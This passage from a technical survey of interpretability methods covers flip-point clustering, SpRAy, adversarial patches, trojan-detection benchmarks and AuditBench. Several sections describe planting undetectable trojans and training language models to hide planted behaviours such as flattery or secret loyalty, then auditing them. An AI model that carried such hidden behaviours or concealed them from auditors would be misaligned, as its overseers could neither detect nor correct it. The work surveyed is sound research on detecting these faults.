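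When importance sampling or splitting succeeds, it also produces inputs that trigger the rare output, which the investigator can examine. The third method can give an estimate without producing any, so the investigator may have no example of what the network reacted to. All three estimates depend on the assumed distribution of inputs. Even if an output has a one-in-a-million probability under ordinary use, someone who already knows which input triggers it can submit that input.

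### Planted sensitivities that no efficient search can find

A person who controls a network's training can plant a trojan, a hidden association that makes a chosen trigger produce a chosen output. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some trojans can't be found efficiently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the altered network can't distinguish it from a normally trained one in any reasonable amount of time. For some kinds of network, this is true even for someone who can read all the weights and the training data.

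This limit is more serious in practice than NP-hardness. NP-hardness means that difficult networks exist, but trained networks may rarely be among them. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a capable adversary can produce one on purpose. Their result doesn't imply that every trojan is undetectable, or that sensitivities that arise by accident in training are equally well hidden. But when an investigator doesn't trust whoever trained a network, a search that finds nothing can't show that the network is free of trojans, however long the search runs.

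## Grouping the findings into classes people can understand

A search can return more results than anyone can read. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, for example, computed nine flip points for each of 60,000 handwritten digits, or 540,000 in all. To learn what a network relies on from that many results, an investigator has to sort them into a few classes and describe each one.

### Sorting five loan decisions

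Suppose a search has found the smallest change that would get each of five refused loan applicants approved. Each change is a list of differences in income, debt and age, measured in units of each field's typical spread.

| Applicant | Change | Length | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 0) | 3.00 | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (2.9, 0.1, 0) | 2.90 | (1.00, 0.03, 0) |
| C | (0, −2, 0) | 2.00 | (0, −1, 0) |
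| D | (0.1, −2.1, 0) | 2.10 | (0.05, −1.00, 0) |
| E | (0, −1.9, 0.2) | 1.91 | (0, −0.99, 0.10) |

The investigator then works through five steps:

1. Choose what to compare. Here it is the direction of the change.
2. Normalise. Put the fields on comparable scales and divide each change by its length, so that large and small changes in the same direction count as alike.
3. Group. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It is 0.999 for A and B, and at least 0.993 for any two of C, D and E. No pair that crosses between these groups scores above 0.05.
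4. Name each group. A and B need to "raise income", and C, D and E need to "lower debt".
5. Count. "Raise income" covers two cases and "lower debt" covers three, with none left over.

Averaging all five changes without grouping them gives (1.2, −1.18, 0.04), which resembles none of the five. It also wouldn't get anyone a loan, because its length is 1.68 and even E, the applicant closest to approval, needs a change of 1.91. An average can fail within a class too. The average for "lower debt" has a length of 2.00, which is too short for D, so it is better to report the range of changes in each class.

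The scaling in step 2 can affect the classes, just as it can affect the nearest flip point. If the investigator measured age in units a tenth as large, E's change would become (0, −1.9, 2), about 46 degrees from C's, and E would probably form its own class.

Step 1, choosing what to group, matters more because each choice answers a different question. Grouping the inputs shows which kinds of case are affected. Grouping the directions of input change shows what would change the answer, and grouping attribution maps shows which parts of the input contributed to it. An investigator with white-box access can also group the network's internal responses, which helps when two features, such as colour and texture, cover the same pixels.

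### Principal components of flip directions

Principal component analysis summarises a pile of changes by a few directions that account for most of it. If r_i is the change for input i, the first component is

v₁ = the vector v of length 1 that maximises Σ (v·r_i)²

Each later component maximises the same sum among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. For the five loan changes, the first two components are about (1, 0.01, 0) and (0.01, −1, 0.03). They account for 59% and 41% of the total squared length and match the two classes.

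Most software subtracts the average change before it looks for components, which gives a very different result. A single component, (0.82, 0.58, −0.02), then accounts for 99.6% of the remaining variation. Following it as advice would mean raising income and debt together, which none of the five applicants needs to do. The component points from the "lower debt" group to the "raise income" group, so it separates them well on a plot but describes neither. An investigator should therefore check that some real changes resemble a component before naming a class after it.

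In 2019, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary applied the method to a network that classified small colour photographs as aeroplanes or ships. They described each image by 2,304 wavelet features and computed the flip point for every image the network got wrong. For ships labelled as aeroplanes and aeroplanes labelled as ships, the directions that corrected the label spanned only 162 and 170 dimensions, respectively. They concluded that a small subset of the features is enough to study the mistakes.

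That conclusion is doubtful, because a set of changes can't span more independent directions than it has members. The network was 84.2% accurate on the test images and made no mistakes on the training images. If the test set was the standard one, with 1,000 images of each class, the network made about 316 mistakes. The two ranks add up to 332, which is slightly more than should be possible but close enough to suggest that almost every mistake had its own direction. The share of the changes' total squared length that the first few components cover would be better evidence of a common pattern.

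The first component itself is more informative. For ships that the network had labelled aeroplanes, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary kept the pixels with a coefficient above 0.05. In many of the photographs, those pixels showed the ship's prow. The paper doesn't report how many, or how often the same pixels show the prow in ships that the network recognised. If ships in this dataset tend to face the same way, those pixels could show the prow whether or not the network recognised the ship.

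Components are easier to read for tabular data because each coefficient belongs to a named field. For the network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, the first component of the changes from "no" to "yes" had its largest positive coefficients for a master's degree, capital gains and private-sector work, and its largest negative ones for a preschool education, unpaid work and capital losses. Simple counts were also useful. Among people below the threshold, the nearest flip point changed the recorded sex from female to male in 11% of cases and from male to female in 0.2%.

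Country of origin also affected the predictions. People recorded as born in Mexico were the most likely to have a different country at their flip point, and Mexico had a large coefficient in the first component. To reduce this influence, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found new flip points for these people with the country held at Mexico, gave each one the label of the person it came from, and added them to the training data. After retraining, Mexico appeared in none of the first ten components, and accuracy rose by 0.05%. Country no longer dominated the flips, but the network could still use fields correlated with it, such as education or occupation.

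### Clustering attribution maps

Components add up and overlap, whereas clustering puts each case in one class. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, clustered attribution maps to find the different reasons a classifier has for the same answer. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner's reactions.) Their method, SpRAy, works as follows:

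1. Compute an attribution map for every image of one class. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a backward pass that divides the output score among the pixels.
2. Shrink every map to 20 by 20 cells.
3. Connect each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Use the pattern of connections to decide how many groups there are, then assign each map to a group.

Step 4 uses a table L = D − W. W_ij is 1 if maps i and j are connected and 0 otherwise, and D lists each map's number of connections on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups with no connections between them. For the loan changes, if A is connected to B, and C, D and E are connected to one another, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely this separate, so the investigator looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

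Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy to study how the classifier that relied on a copyright tag, described in the section on black-box search, recognized horses in photographs from a public benchmark. The classifier is an older kind that is not a neural network. SpRAy found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, it relied on the tag, and the only difference was whether the photograph was upright or wide. SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it can split a single reason into two classes when the important feature appears in different places. A person has to notice this and merge them.

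About a fifth of the horse photographs carried the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed it from a photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the answer changed to "horse". Test scores hadn't revealed that the classifier relied on the tag. Its average precision on horses was 80.5%, compared with 81.6% for a neural network that didn't use the tag. Clustering the photographs themselves didn't reveal the tag either, because it grouped them by colour and composition.

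SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square images, so software had filled the borders by repeating the edge pixels, which in aeroplane photographs are mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to use this border as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected the network's output, which supports the finding.

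Someone still has to look at the clusters, and that takes too long for a dataset with hundreds of classes. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet and added automatic scores that point to the classes most worth inspecting. They also describe a method by Tran and co-workers that uses internal responses to look for trojans. It gives each training image in a class the score

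τ_i = ((a_i − ā)·v)²

Here a_i is the network's internal response to the image, ā is the class average, and v is the direction in which the responses vary most. Images with a planted trigger often come from other classes, so they tend to get high scores. Accidental shortcuts are harder to find this way. A horse photograph with a copyright tag still shows a horse, so it doesn't stand out as much from the rest of its class.

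### Rare and complicated features

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag and the border without knowing about them in advance, but that doesn't show how much SpRAy misses. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on features they had chosen. In one set-up, they trained an image classifier on 1,000 images in two classes, with a misleading feature that matched the class in 98% of them. Each class had 490 ordinary images and 10 exceptions, which SpRAy had to find.

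| Misleading feature | Class | Exceptions | Size of the group found | True exceptions in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the background | Dark square | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Brightness of the background | Bright square | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Opacity of a watermark | Not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Opacity of a watermark | Smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Gender | Blond or not blond | 10 each | No usable group | – |

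The watermark result is surprising because SpRAy became well known for finding this kind of feature. Delzer and Bender point out that all their photographs had a watermark, with opacity ranging from clear to solid, so there was no natural gap between groups. The hair-colour classifier got 38% of its worst group right, compared with 7% for the smile classifier, so it seems to have relied less on the misleading feature. That may also help explain the failure on gender, since clustering maps can't reveal a feature that the network hardly uses.

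SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a different feature from the one it was meant to find. In a set of tissue images from two hospitals, Delzer and Bender wanted it to find a difference in colour, but it picked out a few images with a black bar across them. In the hair-colour set, it often sorted people by background colour. Both may be real shortcuts that arose by chance in a small sample. Someone looking for unknown problems might have counted these groupings as successes.

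Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. The figures in the table come from groups that Delzer and Bender drew by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the feature could get the same result.

Poor groups also limit how well the investigator can repair the network. One repair retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, this raised average accuracy across the groups from 72.5% to 82.7% with the true groups, but only to 76.1% with the groups SpRAy found.

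### One change for many inputs

An investigator can also build the grouping into the search by looking for a single perturbation that works on many inputs. A universal perturbation makes a classifier give wrong answers for most images, whatever they show. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, restrict this to one class of image and one wrong answer. They look for a perturbation p that meets three conditions:

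- For images x of the chosen class, the probability that x + p gets the target answer is at least γ.
- For images of other classes, that probability stays below γ.
- The size of p is at most η.

One such perturbation made a classifier label ostriches as German shepherds, though the classifier still recognised a jellyfish. Akhtar and colleagues argue that a perturbation made for a single image contains information about both the classifier and that image, and that requiring it to work on many images leaves mostly information about the classifier. Ordinary universal perturbations have regular patterns but don't look like objects, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a fixed target class. With a target, the patterns began to resemble features of that class.

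They take this as evidence against the view that ordinary networks rely on features people can't recognise. But the clearest patterns come from a second version of the method, which starts from a seed image and strengthens the parts of the perturbation that most activate the network's deeper layers. Strengthening those parts may favour recognisable shapes, so these pictures are weaker evidence about what the network uses on ordinary photographs.

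Using one perturbation for everyone can also combine separate reasons. Suppose that more income, less debt and greater age never count against a loan applicant. The change (3, −2.1, 0.2) would then work for all five applicants, but its length is 3.67, more than any of them needs, and it hides that there are two ways to get approved. Allowing two changes solves this. The change (3, 0, 0) works for A and B, and (0.1, −2.1, 0.2) works for C, D and E. Such summaries are called group-level counterfactuals. The investigator fixes the number of changes, looks for the set that flips the most cases with the smallest changes, and reports how many cases each change flips.

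### Grouping before the search

DifCluE reverses the order. It first finds groups within the desired class, then generates a change towards each. For loans, this would mean dividing approved applicants into those with high incomes and those with low debts, then showing each refused applicant how to reach either group.

Jain, Sangroya and Vig (2025), in *DifCluE*, did this with photographs of faces. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code z and can rebuild the image from it. They divided the codes of one class into clusters and trained a linear classifier to tell the clusters apart. The classifier's weights w_j give a direction towards cluster j, so the code of the changed image is

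z′ = z + α·w_j

where α sets the size of the change. The investigator can ask for more clusters without retraining the autoencoder.

To test whether the clusters were meaningful, Jain and colleagues gave two attributes, such as blond hair and a fringe, the same label and checked whether DifCluE could separate them. They tested four pairs of attributes. A separate classifier recognised the intended attribute in 83% of DifCluE's images, compared with 53% for an earlier method, DISSECT. The two methods were about equal on most other measures.

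The test was easier than real use in one respect, because Jain and colleagues knew that there were two groups to find. The clusters also come from the autoencoder's codes, not from the responses of a classifier under study, so they show how the faces in a class differ but not whether a classifier responds to those differences. A lender's network, for example, might treat two very different groups of approved applicants the same way. The investigator would need to run the changed inputs through that network to find out.

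### Rules and written descriptions

If-then rules describe a class in a form that anyone can apply. Two figures measure how good a rule is. Coverage is the share of cases the rule applies to, and fidelity is the share of those cases in which it gives the same answer as the network.

For the example network from earlier sections, the rule "yes if x1 is above 0.55, otherwise no" covers every input and agrees with the network on 99.5% of the square. All the errors lie where x1 is between 0.54 and 0.55, and the rule is wrong for half the inputs there. A rule can therefore have high fidelity overall and still be no better than chance for borderline cases, the ones that small changes affect. Overall fidelity is usually lower on real data. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary mention decision rules that Lakkaraju and co-workers fitted to a neural network in 2017, which disagreed with the network on about 15%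 of the data.

For images and text, which have no named fields, a language model can draft the descriptions. The investigator gives it some cases from one class and some from outside it, and asks for a sentence that is true only of the class. To check the sentence, the investigator can hold back 80 cases from the class and 80 from outside it, and ask someone who has read only the sentence to sort them. If the sentence is uninformative, that person will sort about 80 of the 160 correctly.

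A fluent description can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. "Applicants with heavy debts" might be true of everyone in the "lower debt" class, but also of many applicants who need a higher income. A language model trained on a great deal of text about lending could also produce a sensible name from the field headings alone. The investigator can test for this by replacing the headings with neutral labels or by shuffling the cases between classes. If the model describes the shuffled classes in equally confident terms, its descriptions are not evidence that the classes are real. Even an accurate description may cover only a feature the members share, such as a black bar, and not what the network responds to.

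### Choosing the number of classes

Fewer classes are easier to remember, but they describe their members less accurately. One measure of what a grouping leaves out is the sum of the squared distances between each change and the average of its class. For the loan changes, the best groupings give:

| Number of classes | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.32 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0 |

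Going from one class to two removes almost all of the error, and adding more classes reduces it only slightly further. Real data often have no clear stopping point, especially when the feature varies continuously, as the opacity of the watermarks did. The investigator then has to choose the number of classes. Reporting the error for several choices is more honest than presenting one of them as the number of reasons behind the network's outputs.

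Real classes should survive small changes in the procedure. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar groups whether they shrank the maps to 5, 10, 20 or 50 cells across. But one of the plotting methods that Delzer and Bender used tended to split the largest group into several pieces, which could be mistaken for separate strategies. A common measure of stability compares two groupings by the share of pairs of cases that are together in both or apart in both. Moving E into its own class changes two of the ten pairs, so the agreement is 80%. This measure is insensitive to rare classes. With 490 ordinary images and 10 exceptions, a grouping that puts all 500 in one class still agrees with the correct one on 96% of pairs.

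A name chosen after looking at a class's members is suspect, because people can find something in common among almost any set of photographs. "The prow of the ship" is one such name. Someone who knows the name but hasn't seen the grouping should be able to pick out the members. The next section describes how to test a class on new inputs.

The cases that fit no class are also informative, because they may include the most serious faults. If three classes cover 400 of 1,000 flips, the investigator has explained 40% of what the search found. Some clustering methods, such as DBSCAN, can leave cases unclassified, but others, such as k-means, put every case into a class, however badly it fits.

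## Testing whether the explanation is true

Suppose a search suggests that a network recognises ships by their prows. An investigator can test this claim in several ways, but a false claim is much more likely to pass some tests than others.

### Repetition, controls and predictions

The easiest test is to repeat the search with new random seeds and starting points. If one run highlights the prow of a ship and the next highlights the sky, the result is too unstable to interpret. Agreement between runs is only weak support for the explanation, since even a map that hardly depends on the network's weights can be the same every time.

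The investigator can also compare the change with random changes of equal size. Altering the prow should lower the score more than altering the same number of pixels elsewhere by the same amount. But a change found by following the gradient will nearly always lower the score more than random changes do, whether or not the investigator has interpreted it correctly. A stricter test compares the prow with a similar region, such as another part of the hull with as many edges and as much contrast.

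Predicting the effect of a change on unseen inputs is a stricter test of an explanation than checking it on the original inputs. For example, before running the network on new photographs of ships, the investigator writes down roughly how much covering the prow will lower the "ship" score. The photographs need to be new because a search that tries many changes will find some that lower the score on the original photographs by luck.

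The investigator can also build a new input from the explanation alone. If the network relies on prows, pasting a prow from an unrelated photograph onto a picture of an aeroplane should move the answer towards "ship". The pasted prow contains none of the pixels the search produced, so a hidden pattern in those pixels can't cause the effect.

### Pasting one photograph into another

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used this last test on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Searching over pixels mostly gives noise-like patterns that nobody can describe, so they searched through BigGAN, a network that generates images. The search changes the generator's internal numbers, which tends to alter shapes and objects instead of single pixels. Its goal is to find

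the δ that minimises the average over x, t and l of [loss(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target) + penalty]

Here δ is the change to the generator's internal numbers. A produces a patch from δ, applies distortion t (such as a blur or a rotation) and pastes the patch at location l in photograph x. C is the classifier, and the loss is small when C gives the target answer. The penalty discourages fine speckle. Because the search averages over many photographs, distortions and locations, the patch can't depend on the details of one image.

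Optional penalties make the patch look like a real object that doesn't belong to the target class. Without them, the search could produce a picture of a fly to get the answer "fly". As a control, Casper and colleagues pasted in shrunken photographs of the target class, and the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. They also generated 100 disguised patches, printed the ten most effective and photographed each beside nine household objects. The average confidence in the target class was 31%, but it varied widely.

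The researchers noticed coloured circles in the patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies, and guessed that a traffic light might have the same effect. They pasted one into a photograph that the classifier had labelled "bee" with 55% confidence, and it then labelled the photograph "fly" with 97% confidence. Similarly, adding a blue object made the classifier mistake an Indian elephant for an African one, and adding butterfly wings made it mistake a pufferfish for a lionfish.

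These cases are better than typical. For most of the attacks, the researchers allowed themselves ten attempts at choosing a natural image. They then displayed the six photographs, out of 50, in which confidence in the target rose the most. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) later acknowledged in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that a fourth example, meant to make traffic lights look like flies, did not produce the answer "fly".

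The 2023 paper also automates the choice of the natural image, with a method called SNAFUE:

1. Generate ten synthetic patches as before.
2. Run them and 265,457 natural image patches through the network, and record its internal responses.
3. Keep the 300 natural patches whose responses are most like those to the synthetic ones, leaving out any that the network already associates with the target class.
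4. Paste each into 50 photographs and keep the ten that work best.

With this method, natural patches changed the network's answer from bee to fly in 25% of photographs, from Indian elephant to African elephant in 41%, and from pufferfish to lionfish in 24%. These rates are after subtracting photographs that got the target answer without a patch. The network was a ResNet-18, so the weakness isn't confined to the original network.

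Casper and colleagues then ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. It selected 50,000 patches showing objects unrelated to the target, and 6.9% of them produced the target answer in at least half of the photographs. Of the patches cut from pictures of the target class and screened in a similar way, 10.4% did so. The method did much worse when the classes had little in common. When it was used to make the network mistake clothes for traffic lights, lorries and other traffic-related objects, only one patch in 1,000 succeeded in at least half of the photographs.

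A successful paste shows that the object can change the network's answer, but it doesn't always show which property of the object matters. For one pair of dog breeds, some of the pictures SNAFUE returned shared brown fur, while others shared eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass. Finding out which of these mattered would require more pastes that differ in one property at a time.

### Recovering a planted association

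The strongest test uses an association whose answer someone already knows. Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 in 2023 and measured whether interpretation methods could help people find them. They altered a small share of the training images and trained the network for two more passes through the data. There were three types of trigger:

- Patches, such as a smiley face or a clownfish. The researchers pasted a patch onto about one image in 3,000 and changed the label.
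- Styles, such as jellybeans or wood grain. They repainted whole images in the style, again about one in 3,000, and changed the label.
- Natural objects: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a doughnut. They relabelled about one photograph in 1,500 that already contained the object, so that the network learned to call a scene with a fork a cicada.

On new images, the patches and styles produced the planted answer 82% to 100% of the time, and the natural objects did so 31% to 43% of the time. The network's ordinary accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

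The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch trigger. They compared each method's attribution map with the true location of the patch, and used an edge detector as a baseline. Most methods struggled to beat the edge detector, and only occlusion did so consistently. The test suited occlusion because the trigger was a compact square covering about 8% of the image.

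Attribution also had a large head start, because someone who already has an image with the trigger has done most of the finding. The other methods in the benchmark had to create the trigger from scratch. Seven came from earlier work and two, including SNAFUE, were new. Each produced ten pictures per trojan, and 100 people per method tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods, which brought the total to 1,000. Guessing would give 12.5%. Averaged by type of trigger, the percentages of correct answers for six of the methods, and for all nine together, were:

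| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search through a generator (2021) | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Retraining the generator (new) | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE (new) | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Picture that maximises the class score | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Patch made by searching pixels | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| TABOR, a trojan detector | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
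| All nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Searching through a generator helped most with natural objects, where searching pixels usually failed. No method reliably revealed the styles. TABOR's score of 27% is about twice the rate for guessing, but its pictures looked like noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than the wrong ones. A score above chance in a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't prove that a picture showed the trigger.

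The benchmark is probably easier than looking for real faults, because networks learn trojans unusually strongly and each search was given the wrong answer to look for. When a trojan worked on only one class of image, the search was given that class too. Someone investigating an unfamiliar network would have none of this information.

A follow-up contest kept the same network and added a challenge to find four more trojans whose triggers were secret. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that one entry set a new record for helping people recognise the original 12 trojans. That entry and another, TextCAVs, also identified all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. TextCAVs turns a word into a direction in the network's internal responses, then multiplies it by the gradient of the target class's score to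 estimate how strongly the score responds to that concept.

Both of these entries compared the altered network with an ordinary one. TextCAVs, for example, ranked concepts by how much more the altered network responded to them. This works well for checking whether someone has tampered with a known model, but it requires a clean copy, which may not exist. The comparison also misses any fault that both networks share. Style triggers remained hard to identify in 2024.

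### Larger trojan tests and language models

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested trojan detectors on many kinds of network from 2020 onwards. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights, and is fast but becomes less effective on large networks. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would work as a trigger, much as the generator search does. It takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests.

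The detectors often raised false alarms on clean networks, because ordinary training can produce associations that behave like trojans. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and give the example of a network that always associates cows with grass. Although these associations aren't sabotage, they are what someone should find when trying to learn what a network relies on.

A test with planted trojans can also overstate how well a method works if every trojan is strong. In one TrojAI round, each trigger in a language model had to succeed more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors separated the altered models from the clean ones perfectly. The evaluators then tried the detectors on 12 models with weaker triggers, and the worst of the four did little better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers made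 little difference to most detectors. Still, the result on the 12 models shows why a benchmark should include triggers that work only some of the time.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret loyalty to a country, in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it, which made 56 models. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each one with different tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

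| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied openings of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings forced on the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Changing activations in a direction meant to increase honesty | 22.3% |

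In the three most successful set-ups, an extra language model wrote a wide range of inputs and returned all the results. The same techniques were no better than plain chat when the investigator had to write each input itself. The variety of inputs therefore seems to have mattered more than the technique.

White-box tools, which read or changed the model's activations, were less useful overall. They helped somewhat with models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but hardly at all with models trained on examples of it. The comparison may slightly understate their usefulness, because several of them read activations from only 50 general prompts and would miss a behaviour that none of those prompts brought out. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence that the investigating model then ignored or misread, so a method that passes a test on its own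 may still not help the person or program using it.

Researchers who test a method on a model with a planted behaviour need to check that the model actually shows that behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show it more often than the unaltered Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. If a method finds nothing in one of the other six, the planting may have failed rather than the method.

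### What adversarial examples show

Sometimes a change that looks like noise passes every test of prediction, but nobody can say what it depicts. Researchers disagree about whether such changes reveal something the network has learned about the world or only a quirk of the network.

Ilyas and co-workers argued for the first view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of some feature of the image. They distinguish

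usefulness = average of y·f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) that any allowed perturbation δ can produce

For example, suppose shape is 1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of images, while a faint texture is 0.01 or −0.01 and matches in 95%. If we rescale the texture to 1 and −1, the usefulness of shape is 0.8 and that of texture is 0.9. Training for accuracy therefore encourages a network to use the texture. But if a perturbation can move either feature by 0.02 on its original scale, the robust usefulness of shape is 0.78, while that of texture drops to −1.1. A person wouldn't notice this change, but it reverses the sign of a feature that predicts the label.

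The main evidence came from training a network on labels that look wrong. The researchers perturbed each image until a network gave it a different label, relabeled the image to match, and trained a new network on these images alone. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labeled "cat". The new network nevertheless did surprisingly well on ordinary test images. If the perturbations had been meaningless, it would have had nothing useful to learn. In the two-feature example, if the new labels are random, texture always predicts them and shape no longer does, so the new network learns the texture and gets 95% of ordinary images right.

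Others replied that some adversarial examples really are glitches. Also in 2019, Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network but not others trained the same way. These perturbations barely worked on other networks, and training on them taught a new network almost nothing about ordinary images. So glitches exist, but Nakkiran had to add a term to the search to find them, which suggests that an ordinary search usually finds something else.

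A third explanation concerns the way networks store features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, blame superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. The directions that stand for the features then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. For a target feature that overlaps with feature i by ε_i, changing each feature by a small δ_i shifts the reading of the target by

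Σ δ_i·ε_i

If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.2, changing each by 0.01 in the same direction shifts the target by 0.2, although the whole change has a length of only 0.1. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the errors from overlap stay small, but an attacker can change many features together so that the errors add up.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they changed the data so that the networks packed in more features, the networks generally became easier to attack. When they trained the networks to resist attacks, the networks packed in fewer features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links this packing to attacks, using toy models and public datasets.

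Gorton and Lewis tested the explanation on a full-size image classifier, ResNet18, by comparing versions trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They had no direct measure of crowding, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that try to rebuild activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders did better on the more resistant classifiers, which fits the idea that those classifiers' features were less crowded. They varied resistance but could not change the crowding in ResNet18 directly to see whether its resistance changed.

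The two accounts may both be partly right. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested similar toy networks with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Networks trained to resist attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which left more room for the rest. But the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and by my arithmetic the attacks were several times larger than any value a weak feature could take. This made dropping the weak features almost inevitable, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtler features in photographs.

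The relabelling experiment is good evidence that ordinary adversarial examples are not just glitches. It doesn't show whether useful features or crowding explains them, because Gorton and Lewis's crowding explanation also fits the result. If a perturbation works by activating a mixture of useful features, a new network can learn from that mixture. An experiment to tell the two explanations apart would have to change the crowding in a full-size network while keeping its data and features the same. Crowding would be a cause if this changed the network's resistance to attack; otherwise, the features themselves would be the better explanation.

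The answer affects how to interpret a search result. If the perturbation is a faint texture that predicts the target class, an investigator can learn about the class from it, even though people can't see the texture. If the perturbation works through crowding, much of it may consist of features unrelated to the target, and an investigator who looks for the target in it will be misled. The pasting test is useful in both cases because it checks only the part of the finding that someone has put into words.

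### Behaviour that appears only in other contexts

A local search can describe one input correctly and still miss a behaviour that occurs only on other inputs. Two of the patch trojans in the 2023 benchmark each worked on only one class of image. A green star, for example, made the network label a wallet as an orangutan but was not meant to affect anything else. If an investigator who suspects the star pastes it into 100 random photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there is about a 90% chance that none of them shows a wallet, so the star will probably seem harmless.

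The usual reply is to search from many different starting points. The largest gains in AuditBench came from tools that produced varied inputs, which supports this approach. The 2021 generator search also accounts for context by averaging over photographs of one class at a time. The patches that made the network classify bees as flies differed from those that made it classify traffic lights as flies, so the search was finding what mattered in each setting and not just what flies look like.

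This reply only partly solves the problem, because the starting points come from a dataset or a generator, and whoever chose it may have left out the setting that matters. Standard scenarios can even lead an investigator away from the answer. With access to the automated auditor's transcripts, the investigator in AuditBench found one behaviour, deferring to users, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found another, concerning animal welfare, in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. An investigator should therefore report which settings the search covered and limit claims about the network's behaviour to those settings.

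### Changes the network ignores

A network can also fail by keeping its answer when the meaning of the input has changed, which Jacobsen and co-workers called excessive invariance. They showed that an image's content can change completely while a classifier's outputs stay the same. A search for large output changes can't find this fault because the output doesn't change.

Some invariance is unavoidable. For example, a classifier with 150,528 input numbers and 1,000 scores has at least 149,528 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves every score unchanged, to a first approximation. Most of these directions may be harmless, such as slight changes to the background, but one that leads from a "3" to an "8" is a problem. In the example network from earlier sections, the score stays at 1 while x1 rises from 0.6 to 1. If the right answer changed from "yes" to "no" at x1 = 0.8, the network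 would be wrong from there on, and its slope with respect to x1 would be zero over that whole range.

One reply is to turn the search around, looking for the largest change to the input that leaves the output the same:

maximise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) = f(x)

Someone has to judge whether the meaning has changed, because a large distance alone is not a fault. A ship in front of a different sky, for example, is still a ship. For text, writing the pairs by hand is often easier. Adding "not" to a question should usually change the answer, so a model that gives the same answer to both versions has ignored the word.

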